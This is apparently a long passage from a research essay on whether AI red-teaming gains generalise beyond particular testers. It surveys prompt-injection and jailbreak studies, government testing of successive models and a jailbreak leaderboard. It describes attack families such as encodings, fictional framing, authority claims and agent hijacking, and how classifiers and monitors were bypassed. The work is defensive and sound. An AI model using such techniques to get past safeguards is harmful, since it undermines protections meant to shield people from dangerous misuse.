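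A human red team that works with one developer for years may narrow in a similar way. It would become expert in that developer's systems, but its results would be weaker evidence of how other attackers might break in. Partial transfer also makes retests harder to interpret. When an old attack fails on a new model, the new model may be more robust, or the attack may have depended on a quirk of the old one.

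Defenders also seem to learn more from attackers that keep changing. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could refine each attack by querying the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests outside the training set.

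OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and held some attacks back for testing. It trained the model on the weaker half of one collection and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld whole datasets and an entire area of use, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so the training had taught it more than how to resist particular prompts. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios borrowed from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded.

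That last figure comes from tests with GPT-Red, which had also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. The model also resisted every attack in a set that human competitors wrote in 2025; the one apparent success was a grading error. Those competitors were unfamiliar to the model, but their attacks were static and older than it. Neither test let an unfamiliar person watch GPT-5.6 resist an attack and then try something else.

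### Variety and the amount of training data

If repetition is the problem, more varied attacks should help. A clean test would vary the number of strategies among the training attacks while keeping the number of attacks fixed. Damianakis and Psounis cite one such study of jailbreaks, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026), which found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more attack skills. They also cite *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike the training attacks.

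The evidence on prompt injection is less controlled. In *PIPETTE*, the attacker with an extra reward for new strategies broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith broke 68.75%. After reinforcement training on the new attacker's injections, the highest attack success rate was 20.0%, compared with 47.5% after training on PISmith's. With imitation training, the rates were 2.5% and 12.5%. Variety is a plausible explanation for the difference, because the two attackers had such similar success rates on the training pairs. But the new attacker also supplied more injections (8,299 to PISmith's 7,132) and sampled its attacks differently, which may have contributed.

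He and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety by running one attacker with and without a reward for new strategies. For each stretch of 50 training steps, they trained a fresh defender on the attacks from that stretch and tested it with an unseen static attack. Without the reward, the static attack's success rate rose from 20% for the first stretch to 25% for the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favours variety, but the defender trained on the rewarded attacker's last stretch was only as good as the one trained on the other attacker's first.

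A red team's success rate is a poor measure of how varied its attacks are. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an automated attacker that can work through a published list of 34 injection techniques in six classes. They compared two ways of using it against Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, with up to 529 attempts per task pair. Refining an attack already known to work broke 67.0% of the pairs, using 20 techniques. Working through the list broke only 42.9% but succeeded with 31 techniques. A developer who picked testers by success rate would choose the first approach and miss at least 11 techniques that work on its model. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on either set of attacks, so their experiment doesn't show how much training on those 11 techniques would help.

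They also give a simple argument for why coverage matters when measuring robustness. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best available attacker who uses only attack class c. At best, a red team finds the lowest R(c) among the classes it covers. That number is never below the lowest R(c) among all classes, so the red team overstates the system's worst-case robustness unless it covers the class with the lowest R(c).

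An attacker free to try any technique may still miss an effective one. According to Google DeepMind figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker had to stick to one technique, the model survived in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently did not use it enough.

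Training against one kind of attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the company trained the model to recognise injections in tool output. Early versions then became more likely to obey malicious instructions in text that users had pasted into the conversation. In the twenty-family model, a fix in one family leaves the others unchanged, but here the fix seems to have made another kind of attack easier. A red team that tested only tool output would have recorded an improvement.

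### A gain that held up against paid testers

Some training does carry over to new people. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions by their source. Instructions from the company that provides the model come first, then those from the app's developer, then the user's, and finally any text returned by a tool. The training tasks were simple enough for a program to grade. For example, the model might have to keep a PIN secret or avoid a banned word despite a lower-ranked message designed to make it break the rule. Another language model wrote these messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them.

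The researchers then recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, whose education ranged from high school to a PhD. The workers attacked the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one of these systems with one of 19 task types. Workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked.

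Every worker received base pay and could also win a bounty. For each combination of system and task type, the researchers pooled $30 per assigned worker and divided the pool among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pool was usually $510. A worker who was the only one to succeed would receive all of it, which encouraged persistence on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing their methods.

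| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers made about 60% more attempts per task against the trained model but broke only a third as many tasks, so lack of effort can't explain the fall. The model had been trained on attacks from a language model and was then tested by people who could react to what they saw. This is good evidence that training on one attacker's methods can protect against others.

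However, the workers attacked the same 19 types of task that the model had trained on, so the experiment changed the attackers but not their goals. Guo and colleagues also did not recruit the workers as security specialists. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against the finished model, its success rate started low and kept climbing, though the monitor slowed the increase.

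Results on other tasks were mixed. On OpenAI's internal collection of static prompt injections, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. On a set of conversations in which the provider's rules conflicted with the app developer's, the model's score stayed at 86%. The model had less room to improve on the last two, but its failure rate on CyberSecEval 2 fell by only a quarter, from 12% to 9%.

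### New attacks on published defences

Researchers can also expose a tester-specific gain by taking a defence that did well in its designers' own tests and attacking it in other ways. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. According to a summary by Damianakis and Psounis, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which attackers with access to the models' internal workings succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight agent defences tested.

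One of the twelve defences, Meta-SecAlign, is the successor to SecAlign, which trained models on two simple types of attack and reported that they also resisted stronger, unseen attacks. Nasr and colleagues then broke Meta-SecAlign at least 95% of the time. A test with unseen attacks can therefore still overstate how well a defence works if none of the attackers can respond to it.

Some researchers still publish defences tested only against static attacks. Dhouib and colleagues report that their method, RAISED, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for one of Google's Gemma models. The model wrote its own training attacks, so the result shows some protection against attacks from another source. But they say they consider only attacks chosen independently of the defended model, so the 1.0% does not cover an attacker who fails once and tries again.

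He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defences. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points.

### How large the gap would be anyway

An adaptive attacker does better than static attacks against almost any system, because it gets many attempts and learns from each one. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the defences were tuned to the static attacks. Researchers also need to measure the gap on a model that nobody trained or adjusted to resist those attacks, because only the excess over that baseline could come from tuning.

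The undefended model provides a rough version. The table combines success rates for adaptive attacks from He and colleagues with those for static attacks from *PIPETTE*, which used the same model and benchmark. It covers the six defences that appear in both, and each figure is the highest rate for any attack in its group.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | How it works | Static, 420 pairs | Adaptive, 40 pairs | Increase in points |
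|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% | 11.3 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 45.7% | 52.5% | 6.8 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | 25.5% | 27.5% | 2.0 |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test | 33.6% | 50.0% | 16.4 |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a masked second run | 6.0% | 30.0% | 24.0 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | 31.2% | 57.5% | 26.3 |
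| PIGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | 5.7% | 50.0% | 44.3 |

With no defence, the best adaptive attack did 11.3 points better than the best static one. The gap that He and colleagues found for the defended models was 20.1 points, so tuning could explain at most about 9 points of it on average. On Llama, the gap was 4.5 points without a defence and 11.5 with one, so tuning could explain at most 7 points.

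The excess looks larger in relative terms. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate by a quarter against the undefended Qwen3-4B and nearly doubled it against the defended versions. The choice between absolute and relative increases matters because a model that already fails half the time has less room to get worse.

The results for individual defences suggest a possible cause. PIGuard and PromptGuard learned from examples of known injections, and their rates rose most on Qwen3-4B. Spotlighting and sandwiching do not involve training on attacks, and their rates rose by less than the undefended model's. This pattern would result if learning from known attacks produced tester-specific gains. MELON does not fit this pattern well. It compares two runs of the agent instead of learning what injections look like, yet its rate on Llama rose by 26 points, second only to PIGuard's 32. MELON and PIGuard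 had the best static scores on both models among the six defences in the table, so their rates also had the most room to rise. A defence can fail because it fits known attacks too closely or because an attacker finds a way around its mechanism, and the gap looks the same in both cases.

A more useful comparison is between adaptive rates with and without the defence, since both come from the same attackers and the same 40 pairs. Against these attackers, PIGuard cut the highest adaptive rate only from 57.5% to 50.0%, compared with a fall from 46.2% to 5.7% in the static test. Sandwiching did much worse than PIGuard in the static test but cut the highest adaptive rate to 27.5%. Meta-SecAlign, the seventh defence, cut it to 25.0%. Anyone who chose between PIGuard and sandwiching on static results would have picked the less robust defence.

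The numbers are rough. He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs because the undefended model was already vulnerable to at least one static attack on them, which probably raises every figure in the adaptive column, including the baseline. Each pair also counts for 2.5 points, so only PIGuard's increase exceeds the undefended model's 11.3-point increase by clearly more than chance might produce. The undefended model is also an imperfect baseline, because its makers may have trained it on published attacks before release.

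A better experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way and on the same number of attacks, but include the static test's attack families in only one copy's training set. Researchers would then run static and adaptive attacks on both copies, using the same tasks. If the gap between static and adaptive results were larger for the copy trained on the test's families, the difference between the two copies' gaps would directly measure tuning to the test. None of the comparisons described here uses this design.

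### When the attack fails

An attack may fail because of the attacker's limits. The strongest of the six adaptive attacks that He and colleagues ran on Qwen3-4B broke Meta-SecAlign on 25% of pairs, MELON on 30% and sandwiching on 27.5%. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attack success rates against all three defences were 95% or higher in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The two studies used different attackers and budgets, so their figures are not directly comparable, but someone who had seen only the lower figures would have thought these defences far safer than they were.

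The same caution applies to the new defence in *PIPETTE*, which combines the more varied attacker with a revised training method. The researchers hardened three models for this test and attacked them with two adaptive searches, each making about 250 attempts per task pair. The searches broke at most 10% of pairs, whereas the stronger one had broken 92.5% on one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, before the training. The training had used neither the test's tasks nor these searches. But the attacks came from a small, 4-billion-parameter model whose instructions contained nothing specific to the defence. An attacker who studied the defence and designed attacks against it might do much better.

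One of the searches broke none of the 40 pairs on the hardened Llama, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If the pairs are a random sample, a search that succeeds 7.2% of the time would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.072)^40 ≈ 0.05. Testing more pairs would narrow the uncertainty about this search, but would not measure how well a better one would do.

Damianakis and Psounis got a similarly ambiguous result with Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model they attacked. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI, which could revise its attacks, succeeded in 6. The small gap may mean that the model resists attackers in general, or that the open model that wrote AutoPI's attacks wasn't good enough to find what a stronger attacker would.

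Most of these experiments used automated attackers against open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. A released product may add filters, account bans and human review, which could stop some of the attacks that worked in the experiments. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning repeats a strategy because the reward never diminishes, whereas human testers can get bored, read about new methods or ask a colleague. But people also have reasons to repeat themselves, such as the shortage of time that Feffer and colleagues observed.

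## Repeated government tests of successive models

In those experiments, researchers decided which attacks a model learned to resist. Outside teams don't have that control over a released product, but they can test successive versions and compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute has been evaluating models since November 2023. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading systems and found a universal jailbreak in every one whose safeguards it attacked.

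### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known result is in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack on the older one, model A, which then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. For model B, they developed a new attack that took more than seven hours and achieved 89% compliance. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

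AISI treats the two attacks as similarly successful, which is true for a single question, but their success rates would differ more over a long project. If refusals came at random and the attacker could not retry, the attacker would have a 67% chance of getting 20 answers in a row from model A and a 10% chance from model B. Most attackers can retry, which would shrink that difference. AISI also warns that a model's compliance does not prove that its answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

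The public attack worked on model A, so the testers didn't need to invent another, and nobody knows how long a new attack on that model would have taken. Without that time, it is impossible to say how much harder model B was to break with a new method. The table shows four possibilities, assuming model B took exactly seven hours.

| Time a new attack on model A would have taken | Rise in effort for a new attack, from A to B |
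|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 42-fold |
| 1 hour | 7-fold |
| 3.5 hours | 2-fold |
| 7 hours | None |

In the bottom row, model B resists new attacks no better than model A, and the whole 40-fold rise comes from blocking attacks that were already public. That would still protect people, because anyone can copy a public attack, whereas AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop something like the attack on model B. But a developer could achieve this rise just by collecting known attacks and blocking them one at a time.

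Luck may also have played a part. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 276 hours, at the 95% confidence level. AISI does not report how many searches the seven hours are based on. It also chose which results to publish. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as a selection meant to illustrate broad trends.

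Testers get better with practice, which has the opposite effect and makes a later model look weaker than it is. If AISI's experts had become twice as fast in the six months between the tests, they would have needed 14 hours for model B with their earlier skills, and the rise would have been 84-fold. Their tools improve too. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It came too late to affect the published times, but it will complicate comparisons with later ones.

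### Who made the two models

AISI does not name the two models or say whether one company made both, because it did not intend the report to compare particular developers. This leaves a large gap in the evidence. In a separate comparison of two recent models from different companies, AISI's experts needed 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests on one and more than ten times as long on the other. If models A and B also came from different companies, that could account for a tenfold or greater difference between them, leaving an improvement of fourfold or less to explain.

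AISI also does not say whether the maker of model B had worked with it before. By late 2024, AISI was already testing leading developers' models with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, OpenAI's o1 in December. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, that institute already planned when it signed its agreements with the two companies to give them feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with AISI. A company that released a leading model in 2025 could therefore easily have seen AISI's findings on an earlier one, but nobody has confirmed this for model B.

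The AI Security Institute (AISI) links the progress to three changes at several companies: new safety training, monitors that check conversations in real time, and more effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Training and monitors may well help against all attackers. Rapid repair is the most likely of the three to produce gains that hold only against particular testers, because the developer works from the jailbreaks its testers find. AISI does not estimate how much each change contributed.

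### Strong protection against one threat

AISI's other timings show that progress has been uneven. On one model, its experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only ten minutes to find one for requests of another kind. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the difference between models A and B. Jailbreaking an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, took 20 minutes, while jailbreaking a well-defended closed model took five hours.

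AISI offers two reasons for the difference between topics. A company may build a monitor for one category of request and leave the others less protected. Some categories also have few harmless uses, so the company can block them without annoying many ordinary users. Both reasons describe effort spent on one threat, and they explain the ten minutes better than tester-specific gain does, because the same team attacked the model on both topics. If the developer had learned to recognise that team's favourite disguises wherever they appeared, the disguises should have failed outside biology as well.

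A developer can also learn a team's methods in only one subject. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 dealt with biological misuse, so OpenAI was using AISI's findings to repair its biological safeguards while also investing in them. If AISI had measured the five hours on an OpenAI model, either the extra investment or OpenAI's familiarity with AISI's methods could have explained why biological jailbreaks took longer to find than others. Only an attacker whose methods OpenAI had not studied could separate the two explanations, by testing the biological safeguards.

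Greater capability is a less likely explanation for the rise from model A to model B. AISI compared models from six companies using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It measured each model's capability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and its robustness by how often the attacks succeeded. The weak link between capability and robustness mentioned earlier (R² = 0.097) comes from this comparison. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it can decode text that a weaker monitor cannot.

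This evidence is only indirect, because the competition's attacks targeted agents and covered many kinds of malicious request. It suggests that model B was harder to break because its developer worked on its safeguards. It can't show whether that work was broad or narrow, since fixing the testers' favourite attacks one by one is also work on safeguards.

### How broad the repairs were

Accounts from the developers show more clearly what they did with the testers' findings. In September 2025, Anthropic described five kinds of weakness that AISI and CAISI had found in its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. Some of its responses were broader than others.

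| What the government testers found | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Injected text that misled the filters | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards against the whole class of weakness |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and swapped characters | Improved detection so that it works whatever the encoding |
| Universal jailbreaks that hid harmful text in harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
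| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards |

In at least two of the five cases, Anthropic tried to block a whole family of attacks, not just the reported example. If those repairs worked as described, they should also help against other attackers who use the same family. Anthropic doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how well they worked. A fair test of the restructured safeguards would need an attack from the same family that the testers had never reported.

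The fourth row also shows that the testers had adapted to Anthropic, which says they tailored those methods to its defences. Something similar happened at OpenAI when an automated attacker, rather than human testers, trained against a single opponent.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), some of AISI's reports in the same period led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further classifier training. AISI had found settings that let harmful text enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Closing such a gap helps against all attackers, whatever wording they use. OpenAI also improved a monitor against a set of AISI's own jailbreaks, which is much more likely to produce a tester-specific gain. A single collaboration can therefore produce both general and tester-specific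 gains, and a shorter list of open vulnerabilities would not distinguish them.

According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI argues that a real attacker who set off as many flags as AISI did would have been banned before the jailbreak was ready. The system may also protect against new attackers, since developing a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts. But the monitors can only flag attempts they recognise, and a new attacker's methods might look less suspicious than those of AISI, which had tested the system before.

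Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for details and add no measurements of their own. The government testers clearly found flaws that the companies wanted to fix, but the public has no independent figures on how far the fixes extended.

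### The case for testers who return

Both companies nevertheless argue for bringing back the same testers and giving them deep access. Anthropic let the government teams develop attacks on an unprotected model first and then refine them against increasingly strong defences. It says its internal documents helped the teams concentrate on valuable targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar case for the private red teams that have worked on many of the company's launches. They already know OpenAI's policies and safeguards, so they don't have to start from scratch with each model, and many improve their attack techniques over time.

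CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent shows what patient work can find. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand its design before attacking the released version. CAISI found two software flaws but at first considered them useless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to stop anyone from exploiting them. After more analysis, the team saw that it could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A team with less time might well have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

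It is less clear that familiarity with OpenAI made the difference. CAISI had evaluated the company's models for more than a year, but this kind of project was new to both sides, and OpenAI calls it a preliminary step into a new domain. OpenAI gives much of the credit to the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI. A different team with the same skills, access and time might have done as well. The argument for deep access has better support than the one for using the same people, because neither company has published a comparison between returning testers and newcomers with equal access.

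A company will more readily show its internal policies and monitors to people it already trusts. Returning testers are therefore likely to have the deepest access, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of their experience from the benefit of that access. Anthropic doesn't propose relying on returning testers alone. It says that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, attract many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler attacks that require more technical knowledge.

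### OpenAI's releases in 2026

AISI said it aimed to publish its trends report regularly, but by late October 2026 its list of publications did not include a second edition. The seven hours for biological jailbreaks therefore can't be compared with a later time. The newer results come mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing and safeguards, and many of these results concern cyberattacks.

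In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. AISI still needed only six hours to develop the universal cyber jailbreak mentioned earlier, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Six hours is similar to what AISI had needed for biological requests about a year earlier, and far longer than the ten minutes it had needed for requests outside biology on one model. This may be because OpenAI had begun to protect its models against cyber misuse as seriously as against biological misuse. This is a guess, because AISI has not said which company made the model that took ten minutes or whether those requests concerned cyberattacks.

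GPT-5.6 followed three months later. OpenAI said the cyber safeguards of the largest version, Sol, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of testing and repair, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. The increase in blocked activity evidently did not make the safeguards nearly ten times as hard for AISI to break. As in 2025, however, AISI had deeper access than an ordinary attacker, who would probably have needed longer.

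By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If AISI was right, the fixes covered only part of the underlying weaknesses. A team that reran only its old attacks at launch would probably have recorded a large improvement.

OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks shows how large such an improvement can look. OpenAI tested its best automated universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved normally. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% under the jailbreak in the first campaign and 0% after more repairs. The 0% result is for one attack that OpenAI had already studied. AISI's results show that other universal jailbreaks existed, although OpenAI doesn't say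 whether AISI found them before or after these repairs.

AISI's results are also evidence that knowing a tester's habits is not enough by itself to defeat the tester. AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since at least May 2025, so the company had had plenty of time to learn its habits, yet AISI kept succeeding. This may be because AISI was learning new methods as fast as OpenAI was learning the old ones. A returning team can remain a hard test if it keeps changing its attacks and has enough access to see why they fail.

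In July, OpenAI reported findings from four private red teams, all of which it addressed before launching GPT-5.6. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that four private teams had found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The better result may reflect a real improvement, since OpenAI had added new training against jailbreaks, but OpenAI also described the test differently. In July, it first looked for attacks that produced forbidden output on several examples, then used longer tests to decide which were most serious. In September, it first measured how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked, then whether the model stayed capable under the attack. A jailbreak that counted as a finding in July might not have qualified in September.

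The testers' access may have changed as well. In July they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, but for September OpenAI mentions only feedback on what the safeguards had blocked at each stage. It doesn't say whether the same four teams took part. The card also reports no round of jailbreak testing by AISI, the one team known to have broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time. AISI did study Astra, but the work it published in September was about attacks that the model carried out without permission in simulations.

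OpenAI's internal tests of Astra fit a partly general gain. In the regression tests mentioned earlier, none of the old cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark for attacks on software. Systematic variations on established attacks also produced no successful exploits there. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The protection therefore extended to variations on known attacks, but not to every new technique. OpenAI's attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal policies, so outsiders might have found fewer jailbreaks.

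Two outside organisations ran the same tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the models' results easier to compare. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, measured how often each model, with its safeguards in place, refused requests that it should refuse. That rate rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so some of the improvement may have come from greater caution in general. The test is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because it measures how the system handles harmful requests and not how well it resists a determined attacker.

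Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 prompt injections selected from competitions earlier in the year. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. OpenAI ran its own tests with GPT-Red, whose approach it also used to train Astra, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. The different units don't explain the gap, because if Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or 3.5-fold.

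Astra thus improved far more against OpenAI's own attacker than against outsiders' attacks, as would happen if part of the gain were specific to GPT-Red. However, the two tests used different tasks, and Gray Swan had selected its attacks, which could make them harder to resist. Those attacks were also static, so the test didn't measure how Astra would do against outsiders who adapt to it.

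## Independent tests that run the same attacks on several models

OpenAI's results for Astra are hard to interpret because the testers, their access and the definition of a serious jailbreak may all have changed between releases. An independent organisation can avoid part of this problem by running the same attacks on every company's models and judging all the replies in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran on models from four companies in the summer of 2026.

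### Sixty-seven building blocks

FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. It developed a few itself and took the rest from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional document, and 21 add context or pressure, such as a claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text or turn it into another medium, and the remaining 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Combining the techniques can produce more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques. All 1,500 attacks were static.

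The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked inherently dangerous technical questions, and the other half made the harmful intent plain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. The screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the 8-request stage 97% of the time.

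An automated judge counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. These conditions matter because some models now give replies that sound helpful but leave out the dangerous part. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks.

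| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's preferences greatly raised the share of attacks that were universal but made little difference to where the models looked weak. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Across the ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain, the success rates of the two sets of attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert's attacks mostly succeeded more often against the same weak points. However, both sets used the same 67 building blocks, and an attacker with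 other techniques might find other weak points.

### The price of a jailbreak

The costs of $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. Their imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each survivor on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

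c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

where c is the average price of an attempt, s the average chance that a candidate survives the first screen, N the number of candidates, and W the number expected to pass both tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs one cent, a tenth of 1,000 candidates survive the screen, and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and works through 50 candidates, which costs $8.75.

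The last factor, D, corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between each pair of candidates by dividing the number of building blocks the two share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block common to all candidates. Ten equally promising jailbreaks with no overlap count as ten, so D is 1. If every pair overlaps by a third, the ten count as only 10² / (10 + 90 × ⅓) = 2.5 distinct jailbreaks, so D is 4 and the cost in the example rises to $35.

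This correction is debatable. If someone draws at random from a fixed pool, the similarity of the successes doesn't change how soon, on average, they find the first one. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which may lack the one idea that all ten jailbreaks depend on. Similarity also matters once the developer starts fixing jailbreaks, because one fix could block ten near-duplicates but not ten unrelated jailbreaks.

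With the correction, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. Grok is still cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini, but the ranking of Grok's domains changes. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the corrected estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

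When a test finds no universal jailbreak, W approaches zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore set W to about 3. If 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time, so a higher share is unlikely. This gives the lower bound of about $14,200, at 95% confidence. The bound applies to the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more secure.

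### What a clean result covers

The lower bound applies only to someone who draws static attacks from FAR.AI's pool. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, mainly because running a separate search for every combination and request would have cost too much. AISI's experts, who had deep access and could revise their attacks, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. According to notes for The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

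The clean results are some evidence that gains from work with government testers also protect against other attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than a year improving their safeguards, partly with AISI and CAISI, and their models then withstood 1,500 attacks that a different team had put together. If the gains had been entirely specific to the government teams' methods, some of these attacks should have worked. But most of the attacks' building blocks came from public sources that both companies could have studied, so many of the attacks were new combinations of familiar techniques.

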